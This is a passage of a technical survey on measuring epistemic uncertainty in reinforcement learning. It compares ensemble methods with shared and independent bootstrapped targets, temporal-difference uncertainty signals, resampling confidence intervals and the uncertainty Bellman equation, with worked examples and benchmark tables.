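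Fellows and colleagues prove that the two sets of parameters converge if $\beta$ shrinks faster than the learning rate for $\psi_l$ and both updates have locally stable solutions. The theory explains the purpose of a lagged copy, but its conditions may not hold in practice. Practical algorithms usually keep $\tau$ constant, and stability isn't guaranteed. The one-weight example from the previous section, in which the estimates grew forever, has no stable solution.

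Fellows and colleagues tested the method on two control tasks in which the agent is penalized for every movement and finds a reward only after hundreds of well-chosen steps. The method succeeded in all five runs on both tasks, while SAC learned to stand still. A variant without the separate lagged parameters failed on both tasks, and its uncertainty estimates were unstable. Fellows and colleagues take this as evidence that the posterior over operators is the right one to sample from. But removing lagged parameters often destabilizes training for other reasons, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better posterior from that of steadier learning.

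Later work found limits to using such a posterior for exploration. In *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2023) keep the operator interpretation but prove that existing methods of this type can fall arbitrarily far short of the *Bayes-optimal* policy. That policy collects the most reward on average across every environment the agent considers possible, accounting for what the agent will learn as it acts. Idealized versions of earlier methods, including the one from 2021, failed in a simulated search-and-rescue task.

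### Uncertainty that has to add up along a trajectory

An agent that is unsure about its environment can imagine several environments, each with its own value function. Every one of these functions obeys the Bellman equation, so uncertainty in one state has to fit the uncertainty in the next. Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, turn this into two conditions on a distribution over value functions $Q_\theta$, such as an ensemble. One concerns the mean and the other the variance $\mathbb{V}$:

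$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[Q_\theta(s,a)] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}_{r,s'}[r + \gamma Q_\theta(s',\pi(s'))]\big]$$

$$\mathbb{V}_\theta[Q_\theta(s,a)] = \mathbb{V}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}_{r,s'}[r + \gamma Q_\theta(s',\pi(s'))]\big]$$

Suppose three ensemble members estimate the value of $s_3$ in the chain as 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Since $s_2$ leads to $s_3$ without reward, their estimates for $s_2$ should be 0.72, 0.9 and 1.08. If all three estimates are 0.9 instead, the mean condition holds but the variance condition fails. The ensemble then shows no uncertainty about the value of $s_2$, even though that value depends entirely on the uncertain value of $s_3$.

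Their Lemma 1 states that if the conditions fail, the mean and variance of $Q_\theta$ are biased for every belief about the environment. This is too broad. At $s_3$ the target is just the final reward, which the formulas treat as known, so the variance condition requires zero uncertainty there, even though an agent that has never received that reward should be unsure about it. The proof also treats variance as linear, but halving a quantity divides its variance by four. The conditions do hold where the agent knows the immediate reward and what follows, as at $s_2$. The uncertainty Bellman equation, an earlier method, has a separate term for uncertainty about the immediate step.

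Theorem 1 concerns networks with too few free parameters to meet the conditions. The value is $w^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is the output of the last hidden layer and $w$ contains the $n$ final weights. Many methods put a distribution only on $w$, or treat $w$ as independent of the other weights. For these methods, the mean condition gives one linear equation in the average of $w$ for each state-action pair. If more than $n+1$ pairs have distinct predictions and values that don't yet match their average targets, the equations generally have no common solution, and the estimates are biased. With 64 units in the last hidden layer, 66 such pairs are enough. The variance condition can use the $n^2$ covariances of $w$, but for this network it fails in the same way above 4,096 pairs.

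Part of this problem also exists in supervised learning, where a model with 64 adjustable weights can't fit thousands of arbitrary fixed labels. Value learning adds the requirement that predictions, and the uncertainty about them, be consistent from state to state. The theorem also doesn't cover ensembles of separate networks, because their weights are not independent in the required way. Flennerhag and colleagues used such an ensemble in their smaller experiments.

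### Comparing temporal-difference errors

Their remedy is to measure disagreement about a transition that the agent has already observed. For a transition $\tau = (s,a,r,s')$, each ensemble member $k$ has a temporal-difference error, the gap between its target and its estimate:

$$\delta_k = r + \gamma Q_k(s',\pi(s')) - Q_k(s,a)$$

The uncertainty signal, which they call Temporal Difference Uncertainties (TDU), is the standard deviation of these errors across the ensemble. Every member's error is computed from the same reward and next state, so randomness in the environment doesn't add to the spread on that transition.

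Taking a difference also cancels much of any bias that consecutive states share. If the average estimate is too high by $b$ in both states, the average temporal-difference error is off by

$$\gamma b - b = (\gamma - 1)\,b$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bias of 10 becomes −0.1. In the corresponding case for the variance, the bias is multiplied by $(1-\gamma)^2$, or 0.0001.

The bias need not be constant. By Theorem 2, the error in the mean shrinks as long as the bias in the next state has the same sign and is less than $2/\gamma$ times as large. Otherwise the method can increase the error. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a bias of +1 in one state and −1 in the next gives an error of $-0.9 - 1 = -1.9$, almost twice the original. A next-state bias of +3 gives an error of 1.7. For the variance, the theorem also restricts the ratios by which the true values and the squares and products of the estimates change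 between the two states. The theorem states wide ranges for these ratios, but the proof only establishes the result when all of them are close to 1. Flennerhag and colleagues expect most transitions to qualify and name large changes in reward as a likely exception.

The subtraction also removes some genuine uncertainty. The three members that value $s_3$ at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 value $s_2$ at 0.72, 0.9 and 1.08, with a standard deviation of 0.18. But their temporal-difference errors for leaving $s_2$ are all zero, so TDU is zero there. It is 0.2 for leaving $s_3$, where the unknown reward is. TDU is therefore closer to uncertainty about the individual step than to uncertainty about the whole return. It also requires the reward and next state, so an agent can't use it to check an action before taking it.

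For exploration, Flennerhag and colleagues restore the long-range part of the uncertainty by adding TDU to the reward and training a second ensemble on the sum. This ensemble learns to assign higher value to actions that lead to distant states where the first ensemble is uncertain. Keeping the two ensembles separate prevents a loop in which uncertainty raises the estimated reward and the higher reward raises the uncertainty.

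They tested this on Deep Sea, using 21 grid sizes from 10 to 50. Only one of the $2^N$ policies in a grid of size $N$ ever finds a positive reward, which is about one in a million when $N = 20$. In a random version of the task, each step has a $1/N$ chance of ruining the episode, so even the perfect policy fails nearly two-thirds of the time. Of the seven methods they compared, only TDU was close to optimal on both versions. The methods that act on a sampled value function did well on the version without randomness but much worse on the random one.

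Flennerhag and colleagues attribute that drop to biased uncertainty estimates, although they didn't measure the bias itself. In their most informative test, they replaced the spread of temporal-difference errors with the spread of the values and changed nothing else. Performance fell, which shows that the temporal-difference version is a better exploration bonus in these tasks, but not that its size correctly measures ignorance. On Deep Sea, TDU also depended on adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member, which keeps the members from becoming too similar.

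They added TDU to R2D2, a large-scale Q-learning agent with memory, and trained it on Atari games for 20 billion steps with eight random seeds. Across seven games that are hard to explore, the average score relative to humans rose by 30% over the baselines. The table shows six of these games. The scores for NGU, a method that rewards the agent for reaching new states, come from a different training setup.

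| Game | Average human | R2D2 | R2D2 with TDU | NGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 15,680 | 13,000 | 14,100 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 2,061 | 5,233 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 5,323 | 40,544 | 100,000 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 3,787 | 14,712 | 4,900 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 1,971 | 2,000 | 1,700 |

TDU made no difference in Pitfall! but a large one in Private Eye and Solaris. Flennerhag and colleagues conclude that Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge require exploration based on the states themselves. When rewards are very rare, all members of an ensemble can predict a value of zero for a new room, so their agreement does not show that the room is familiar.

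### Confidence intervals by resampling

In frequentist statistics, uncertainty is how much an estimate would vary if the agent collected its data again. For a fixed policy, this variation is well defined even when the targets move. Suppose a single state leads back to itself, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and independent noise of variance 1 in every reward. After 10,000 steps, the standard error of the average reward is 0.01. The estimated value is that average divided by $1-\gamma$, so its standard error is 0.1. A regression that treated the final bootstrapped targets as fixed labels would give a standard error of 0.01, ten times too small, because it would ignore the error in the value estimate inside each target.

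Resampling can account for that error by repeating the whole learning process. Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, run extra copies of the learner on the same trajectory and multiply each copy's learning rate at every step by a random weight, either 0 or 2. Each copy skips about half the transitions and gives the others double weight. Each copy also computes its targets from its own estimates, so an error in one state spreads to earlier states as it does in the original learner.

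Peng and Zhang study learners that keep a separate estimate for each of finitely many states and learn the full distribution of returns, not just its mean. They average the estimates $\eta_t$ over all $T$ steps and prove that the error of this average $\bar\eta_T$ approaches a Gaussian distribution:

$$\sqrt{T}\,(\bar\eta_T - \eta^\pi) \Rightarrow \mathbb{G}$$

Here $\eta^\pi$ holds the true return distributions. The difference between a resampled average and the original average, scaled in the same way, approaches the same $\mathbb{G}$. The spread of the copies therefore gives valid confidence intervals for the mean return, its variance and its quantiles. The early movement of the targets does not affect the limit because it fades faster than the noise. The proof uses the fact that the temporal-difference error at the true solution averages to zero in every state, which makes errors at different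 times uncorrelated.

That can fail when several states share parameters. Zeng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Difference Calibration of Black-Box Simulators*, give an example with two states, +1 and −1, in which the reward equals the state. The agent tends to stay where it is, with a correlation of $\varrho$ between one state and the next. The learner has only one number $\theta$ to describe the value of both states, and temporal-difference learning settles on $\theta = 0$. The temporal-difference error is then +1 in one state and −1 in the other, so it keeps its sign for long stretches. Because the copies draw a new weight at every step, they miss this correlation, and their standard error is too small by a factor of

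$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\varrho}{1+\varrho}}$$

With $\varrho = 0.8$, the factor is one third. A nominal 95% interval based on many copies would contain the right $\theta$ only about 49% of the time, and more data would not fix the shortfall.

This contradicts a 2023 theorem by Ramprasad and colleagues that the method is valid for linear value functions on such trajectories. Peng and Zhang still cite that theorem. Zeng and colleagues show that the intervals are valid if the model can represent the true values exactly. A table with one entry per state can do that, so the result is compatible with Peng and Zhang's theorem. A neural network usually can't represent the values exactly, and neither proof covers a policy that changes during training.

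Even a valid interval may describe the wrong quantity. In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varrho = 0.8$, the true values are about 3.6 and −3.6. A valid interval would describe how precisely the learner has found $\theta = 0$, which is far from both.

Resampling also fails to capture uncertainty about states outside the data. In Peng and Zhang's method, all copies start from the same initial table, and an entry changes only when the agent visits its state. The spread across copies is therefore exactly zero for any state the agent has not yet visited.

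## Ensemble disagreement under shared and independent targets

The members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights, so unlike the resampled copies, they can disagree about states the agent has never visited. With bootstrapped targets, their initial estimates also affect the labels. The meaning of their disagreement then depends on whether each member computes its own target or all members train on a shared one.

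### Two learners on the chain

Two learners estimate values for the three-state chain, whose true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. One starts with an estimate of +1 for every state, the other with −1. In each sweep, each learner sets its estimate for every recorded state to that state's current target. With *independent targets*, each learner computes its targets from its own estimates only. With a *shared target*, both learners fit the same number, here the reward plus the discounted average of their two estimates for the next state. The table gives half the gap between their estimates for $s_1$, which for two learners equals the standard deviation.

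| After sweep | Independent targets, complete data | Independent targets, no record of leaving $s_3$ | Shared mean target, complete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

With independent targets, the first sweep gives $s_1$ the values 0.9 and −0.9, because each learner discounts its own starting guess for $s_2$. The final reward reaches $s_2$ in the second sweep and $s_1$ in the third, after which the starting guesses no longer matter. If the data lacks the transition out of $s_3$, the guesses there stay at +1 and −1. Each learner discounts its guess twice, so the values of $s_1$ settle at 0.81 and −0.81 however long training lasts.

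After the second sweep, ensemble disagreement is 0.81 in both cases, but one requires another sweep while the other requires a transition missing from the data.

The shared target removes the disagreement in the first sweep. The two starting guesses average 0, so both learners value $s_1$ at 0, which is wrong by 0.81, until the third sweep. If the transition out of $s_3$ is missing, they keep valuing $s_1$ at 0 indefinitely and disagree only at $s_3$. A shared mean target therefore does not carry disagreement from the state with missing data back to the states that lead there.

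### A false alarm or a fair warning

With complete data, the disagreement of 0.81 after the second sweep wrongly suggests that $s_1$ is unfamiliar, since the learners have every transition they need. It does correctly signal that the value estimate is unreliable. The learners' average estimate is 0 and the true value is 0.81, so a system that chose actions by that average would have good reason to be careful.

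The exact match between disagreement and error is a coincidence. If the learners had started at 5 and 5.2, their estimates for $s_1$ after two sweeps would be about 4.05 and 4.21. Half the gap between them would be 0.08, but their average would be too high by 3.3. Disagreement indicates unfinished learning only if the starting estimates are spread widely enough to cover the true value.

In the chain, more training separates the two causes of disagreement, because only the disagreement from unfinished learning fades. It can fade slowly in long tasks. For a state that leads back to itself, with a discount factor of 0.99, each sweep shrinks the gap between two ensemble members by only 1%, so 37% of it is left after 100 sweeps. A policy that changes during training also adds new disagreement whenever it switches to actions on which the members still differ.

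How much an ensemble disagrees about a state's value can depend on the policy being evaluated, even if the data and the networks' training procedure stay the same. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, trained 128 value functions on a chain of states in which the recorded agent always took the same action. They then evaluated policies that took a second, unrecorded action with varying probability. Disagreement was highest in the early states, from which a policy was likely to take the unrecorded action at some point, and low near the end of the chain. It was also low for policies that almost always took the recorded action.

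### The neural tangent kernel

In a neural network, training on one state also changes the estimates for others. The *neural tangent kernel* measures this effect. For inputs $x$ and $x'$, it takes the derivatives of the network's output with respect to all its weights and multiplies them together, weight by weight:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

A large positive value means that a small training step that raises the output at $x'$ also raises it at $x$. The kernel normally changes during training. For suitably scaled networks of infinite width, however, it stays constant and is the same for every random start. The output after training to convergence on inputs $X$ with labels $y$ is then

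$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big)$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network. Suppose there is one training input, whose kernel value is 1 with itself and 0.5 with a new input. A network that starts with outputs of 1 at the training input and 2 at the new one, and learns the label 10, ends at $2 + 0.5 \times 9 = 6.5$ on the new input. A network that starts at 0 and −2 ends at 3. If the label were 20, they would end at 11.5 and 8. The gap is 3.5 either way, so disagreement depends on the random starts and on where the data lie, and the labels have no influence on it.

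Zanger and colleagues point out that this fixed-label result does not apply directly to value functions trained on bootstrapped targets. Their own kernel analysis covers such training, and they use it to prove that a single network's error can match an ensemble's variance. Three years earlier, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) used a simpler analysis in *Why So Pessimistic?*. They held the policy fixed and treated learning as a series of complete regressions, so the fixed-label formula applies to each round.

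### Back up first or take the spread first

Ghasemipour and colleagues study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. If the agent overrates an action that isn't in the dataset, it can't correct the estimate by trying the action, so many offline methods use deliberately low estimates. A common choice is a *lower confidence bound*, the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation.

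That subtraction can happen in two places. With independent targets, member $i$ learns from its own estimates, and the algorithm computes the bound only when it needs a value for choosing actions:

$$y_i = r + \gamma\,Q_i(s',\pi(s'))$$

With shared targets, the bound is already part of the label that every member fits:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\text{mean}_i\,Q_i(s',\pi(s')) - \text{std}_i\,Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\Big)$$

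Their Theorem 3.1 compares the resulting penalties for very wide networks. Let $X$ be the recorded states and actions, and $X'$ the next states with the policy's actions there. The matrix $C = \Theta(X',X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ gives the change in the estimate at each next state when the target of a recorded transition rises by one. Let $\varepsilon_i = Q_i^{(0)}(X') - C\,Q_i^{(0)}(X)$ be the part of member $i$'s random starting estimates that regression leaves in place. Finally, $B = 1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$ backs up an error through all later rounds. After many rounds, the amounts subtracted from the mean are

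$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(B\varepsilon_i)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\varepsilon_i^2\big]}$$

Independent targets back up each member's error and then take the spread. Shared targets take the spread first and back up the result.

If all entries of $B$ are positive, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one. Suppose a trajectory has 100 undiscounted steps, each contributing an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With shared targets, the standard deviations add up to a penalty of 10. With independent targets, the unrelated errors partly cancel, so the variances add up instead and the penalty is the square root of their sum, which is 1. In the three-state chain with its last transition missing, only one quantity is unknown, so no errors can cancel and both rules give $s_1$ a lower bound of −0.81.

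The entries of $B$ can also be negative, because raising a target in one place can lower an estimate elsewhere. For example, if a straight line passes through two data points at 0 and 1, raising the label at 0 by one lowers the line's value at 2 by one. Lowering the label at 0 out of caution would therefore raise the estimate at 2.

Suppose the backup for one estimate has weights 1 and −0.9, and the corresponding standard deviations are 0.5 and 1. The shared penalty is $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$, so subtracting it raises the estimate by 0.4, although the penalty is meant to make the estimate more cautious. The independent penalty is a standard deviation, so it cannot be negative. Here it would be about 1.03 if the two errors are unrelated.

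The proof also explains the disagreement measured in the chain. With independent targets, the disagreement includes an extra term that comes from unfinished learning and shrinks with every round, provided that learning converges. The disagreement that remains comes from places where the data do not determine the value. With shared targets, the disagreement is the same after every round, so it does not show how far learning has progressed. Neither formula for the disagreement includes rewards, so an ensemble of very wide networks would disagree just as much if every recorded reward were zero.

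Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated a small problem with linear value functions to check that the sign can change. States and actions each had 30 random coordinates, and the next state did not depend on the action. Each run used five episodes of five steps and a discount factor of 0.5. Of 1,000 runs, 221 met the condition for convergence and produced a bonus instead of a penalty for at least one next state. The flaw is therefore easy to produce, but the count does not estimate how often it occurs in practice, because states in a real control task are not purely random.

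A more serious limit of the theory is that it describes networks whose ensembles represent uncertainty less well than those people use, although the difference it identifies between the two rules is real. In a further experiment, Ghasemipour and colleagues had an agent move along a line from −1 to 1 and deleted all data from the middle third. They evaluated a policy that always moves right. Its value should be uncertain everywhere to the left of the gap's right-hand edge, because from there the policy has to pass through states with no data. An ensemble of 64 modestly sized networks with independent targets showed this pattern. When the researchers widened the networks using the scaling that the theorem assumes, the ensemble's spread became very small and the pattern disappeared. With a different scaling, which lets wide networks keep learning features from the data, the pattern survived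 at every width they tried.

### Tests on offline benchmarks

Ghasemipour and colleagues built MSG, an offline algorithm that uses independent targets. Its policy maximizes the ensemble's mean minus four or eight standard deviations. They compared it with two versions that differ in only two lines of code. One uses the shared lower bound as the target, and the other uses the shared minimum over all members.

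On simulated running robots, with ensembles of four networks, the shared minimum did as well as MSG, while the shared lower bound did worse than a single network. Increasing the ensemble to 64 networks made the shared minimum markedly worse on 7 of 12 datasets but didn't change MSG's performance.

In the antmaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and the data contain only runs along arbitrary paths. The agent has to join pieces of different runs, and it receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Both shared-target versions failed completely, with 4 networks and with 64. The table compares MSG with IQL, the strongest earlier method, which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. Scores are the percentage of attempts that reached the goal.

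| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small, diverse | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The shared versions were run with only two random seeds per setting, but the difference between complete failure and success rates above 70% is too large to attribute to that. Better uncertainty estimates may not fully explain the difference, though. The experiments scored the final policy and did not measure whether disagreement tracks the error in the values. MSG also has an optional term that pushes down the values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. In five of the six mazes, the best setting with 64 networks used that term, so disagreement alone was usually not enough.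 Ghasemipour and colleagues found the term especially useful when the dataset contains only expert behavior, where the networks have not been trained on the results of bad actions and cannot predict them accurately.

### Cheaper ensembles

Training 64 separate value networks takes a lot of compute, and image classification researchers had already developed several approximations. A *multi-head* ensemble shares all layers except the last, which has one output per member. *MIMO*, short for multi-input multi-output, feeds several copies of the input through a single network, which produces several predictions. A *batch ensemble* shares one weight matrix per layer and gives each member two small vectors that rescale the matrix. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried all three in MSG. The table shows training speed relative to a single network.

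| Type of ensemble | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |

A multi-head ensemble of 64 is eight times as fast as 64 separate networks. On the running robots, the approximations were competitive, and batch ensembles did best, as they had in supervised learning. On the medium and large mazes, all three approximations failed in most of the eight settings tried, whether they had 4 members or 64. This may be because shared layers make the members' errors more alike, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

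Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026) report better results on the easier tasks with a more recent design. In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they combine the weights of a batch ensemble with a shared minimum target. On fifteen datasets of running robots, their method averaged 83.6 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. EDAC, a well-known method with ten separate networks, averaged 71.2. Training took 17.8 seconds per epoch, against 103 for PBRL, another ensemble method. But they did not test their method on the mazes, where the earlier approximations failed, so the result does not show that a low-compute ensemble can replace separate networks when the agent has to combine pieces of different trajectories.

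### The case for shared targets

Shared targets became popular because they counter overestimation. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, if every target uses the highest estimate and each later state is overestimated in the same way, the error grows towards $0.9 \times 1.54 / 0.1 \approx 14$. A low shared target interrupts this growth before the error spreads to earlier states.

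Sharing targets also makes training more stable. If the shared target averages ten estimates with unrelated errors, it has a tenth of the variance of a single estimate. With independent targets, a member whose estimates diverge upwards keeps learning from its own inflated values. If the shared target is the minimum over all members, that member's estimate has no effect on it as long as another member's is lower.

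Taking the minimum over more networks makes the target more pessimistic. By an approximation that Nguyen and colleagues use, the lowest of 4 normally distributed estimates lies on average about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 10 about 1.6 and the lowest of 64 about 2.3. This may partly explain why the shared minimum performed worse when Ghasemipour and colleagues went from 4 networks to 64. At that size, their comparison of shared and independent targets changes the degree of pessimism as well as whether the targets are shared.

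MSG deals with overestimation through its policy, which avoids actions on which the ensemble members disagree and chooses the next action used in each member's target. This works only if the members disagree about the actions they overrate.

### The curse of diversity

Independent members can also perform worse at the task. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn while acting. Ten members, each with its own value function, a lagged copy of that function, and its own targets, took turns controlling whole episodes and stored all their experience in one replay buffer. Each member therefore had as much training data as a lone agent, but had produced only a tenth of it.

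Individual ensemble members did worse than a single agent in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks. Having the members vote on each action, or averaging their actions in the robot tasks, often made up the difference. This helps explain why earlier studies, which usually reported only the combined policy, overlooked the loss.

To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical batches of data, with an active agent controlling 90% of the episodes and a passive agent controlling 10%. The passive agent did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the gap between an ensemble member and an agent trained alone. The two gaps also tended to be largest in the same games. Since both agents learned from the same transitions, the difference must come from the passive agent's difficulty in learning from behavior that was mostly not its own. An agent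 that overrates an action tries it in its own episodes and sees the result, but a passive agent rarely gets that correction.

This problem comes mainly from data collection, not moving targets. It does not carry over directly to MSG, which has one policy and a fixed dataset. For exploring agents, though, it makes disagreement harder to interpret. Ensemble members may disagree strongly about a state that is covered by one another's experience because they learn poorly from that experience.

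The remedies helped only partly. A larger replay buffer narrowed the gap in two robot tasks but mostly did not in the four Atari games that Lin and colleagues tested. Smaller ensembles and shared layers improved the individual members but made them more alike, so voting among them helped less.

Their remedy, CERL, lets ensemble members learn from one another while each keeps its own targets for its main value estimates. Each member has extra outputs that learn to predict the other members' values, and these outputs serve only to improve its internal features. They increased the parameter count of the ten-member Atari ensemble by at most 5%. On a simulated humanoid with a small replay buffer, the gap between an ensemble member and a lone agent fell from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. The combined policy also improved.

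### Offline methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent offline methods differ in whether their value networks share a target. *Real-Time Diffusion Policies for Games* (2025) trains its value networks with independent targets to keep them diverse, then uses either their mean or a lower confidence bound to improve the policy. *GEM* (2026) trains every network on one common target and takes their minimum as its cautious estimate.

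*SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (2025) compares two shared targets, the minimum and the mean minus a standard deviation. Only the minimum version includes a term that keeps the networks diverse, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the target from the effect of that term.

EDAC introduced a diversity term that penalizes networks whose estimates respond in the same way to small changes in the action. The shared target still pushes the networks towards agreement on recorded actions, but the diversity term makes them diverge on others. The amount of disagreement then depends partly on the penalty strength the designer chooses, so disagreement is harder to interpret as a measure of missing data.

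In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) acknowledge that if all members fit a common target and nothing else keeps them apart, the best fit is a single estimate with no spread, as in the chain. They list early stopping and penalties based on a prior among the ways to prevent this.

Chenreddy and Delage's own method changes how the target combines the members' estimates. Suppose one member estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 0, and another estimates them as 0 and 10. The usual minimum takes the lowest estimate for each action separately and gets 0 and 0, a combination that neither member predicts. It therefore assigns 0 to a policy that picks each action half the time, although both members predict 5 for that policy. Chenreddy and Delage first average over the policy's actions and then take the worst case over a set of plausible value combinations.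 With a suitable set, this gives 5 in the example. The target is less pessimistic, but all members still share it.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) tries to put disagreement on a common scale. The method sets aside part of the data, measures the temporal-difference errors there, and divides the ensemble's disagreement by a high quantile of those errors. The quantile has a statistical guarantee, but Upadhyay notes that the guarantee holds only at calibration, because the ensemble keeps learning afterward. The guarantee also covers only temporal-difference errors, which can be zero even when the value is wrong, as in the chain.

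UNIQ also subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from its shared targets, and the right multiple varies from task to task. With a multiple of 1, the score on one hopping-robot dataset was 13.7, compared with 58.1 without the penalty. Tuning the multiple for each task gave an average of 59.4 on four datasets, only slightly above the 57.7 average with no penalty on any of them. These tests used a single random seed.

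Shared targets remain competitive on the running robots. In Upadhyay's compilation of scores on nine datasets, EDAC, which uses shared targets, has the highest average at 92.9, compared with 85.2 for UNIQ and 81.6 for IQL. The evidence against sharing comes mainly from the mazes, where reward is rare and errors propagate back through many steps.

In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) use a related shortcut for online learning. They train several copies of a value table on random halves of the agent's transitions and use the spread among the copies as a penalty for risk. Unlike the resampled learners of Peng and Zhang, all the copies take their targets from one primary table, so the spread leaves out errors in that table's estimate of the next state's value. The penalty can still make an agent's behavior steadier, and Panda and colleagues report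 large reductions in the variability of returns. Their convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay bounded, so it holds even if the spread is a poor estimate of uncertainty.

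## Uncertainty about one step and uncertainty about the return

The spread among Panda and colleagues' value tables reflects uncertainty about only one step. That would be enough for a classifier, because the right label for a photograph depends only on that photograph, but a value also depends on what comes later. An agent may have walked down a corridor a thousand times and learned every reward along it, but if the corridor ends at a door the agent has never opened, the value of entering the corridor is still uncertain.

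*Local uncertainty* is epistemic uncertainty about the immediate reward and the next state. *Value uncertainty* is epistemic uncertainty about the whole discounted return. In the corridor, local uncertainty is close to zero but value uncertainty is large. More walks down the corridor would reduce local uncertainty further, but the agent can learn the value only by opening the door.

A perfect model of the environment doesn't remove the uncertainty in a learned value function. The game-playing program AlphaZero knows the rules of its game and searches ahead, but it evaluates the positions where the search stops with a value network trained on its own games. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) note in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* that measuring such a network's uncertainty requires considering both whether it was trained on the state and how uncertain its training targets were.

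### Carrying variance backwards

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derive a rule for computing value uncertainty from local uncertainty. Their agent has a posterior over environments. Each draw from it fixes the mean rewards $\hat\mu$ and the transition probabilities $\hat P$, and these determine a value function for a given policy $\pi$:

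$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat\mu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'|s')\,\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

Value uncertainty is the variance of $\hat Q$ over these draws. This posterior is based on observed rewards and transitions, which do not change, so it avoids the false premise of regression on bootstrapped targets that the targets are fixed.

The derivation holds the policy fixed and assumes that an episode never visits the same state twice. Any task with a time limit can meet this condition if the same state at different time steps counts as different states. The derivation also assumes that mean rewards lie in a known range, so that no value exceeds some $Q_{\max}$ in magnitude, and that the agent's beliefs about different states are independent.

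The reward at the current step is then independent of everything later, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances. The later part is harder, because it multiplies two uncertain quantities, $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$. O'Donoghue and colleagues bound it in two steps. They replace the square of an average over next states with the average of the squares, which is never smaller. Then, where the next state's squared value multiplies the uncertainty about the transition, they replace it with $Q_{\max}^2$. This gives

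$$\text{Var}[\hat Q(s,a)] \le \nu(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}[\hat Q(s',a')]\big]$$

$$\nu(s,a) = \text{Var}[\hat\mu(s,a)] + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\text{Var}[\hat P(s'|s,a)]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat P(s'|s,a)]}$$

Here $\nu$ is the local uncertainty. Replacing the inequality with an equality and adding a discount factor gives the *uncertainty Bellman equation*:

$$U(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',a')\big]$$

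The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.81. For a fixed policy, the equation has exactly one solution, which is never below the true variance. Flennerhag and colleagues used a similar relation between consecutive states to test for bias, whereas this equation is used to compute the uncertainty.

In the three-state chain, suppose that every reward has noise of variance 1 and that the agent knows where each action leads. With no prior information about the rewards, the variance of each estimated mean is 1 divided by the number of records. The calculation starts at the end of the chain:

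| State | Records of leaving it | Local variance | Value variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $s_2$ | 100 | 0.01 | $0.01 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.82$ |
| $s_1$ | 100 | 0.01 | $0.01 + 0.81 \times 0.82 \approx 0.67$ |

About 97% of the value variance at $s_1$ comes from $s_3$. A million recorded transitions out of $s_1$ would lower that variance only from 0.674 to 0.664.

As with shared targets, adding up standard deviations instead of variances exaggerates the uncertainty over many steps. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that earns one noisy reward with an action that starts a chain of ten smaller rewards whose noise has the same total variance. After both actions have been tried equally often, the equation correctly gives their values the same variance, but adding a bonus proportional to the standard deviation at each step would make the total bonus about 3.2 times as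 large for the chain. In their simulation, the agent with such a bonus took much longer to discover that the single reward was better.

### A second output for uncertainty

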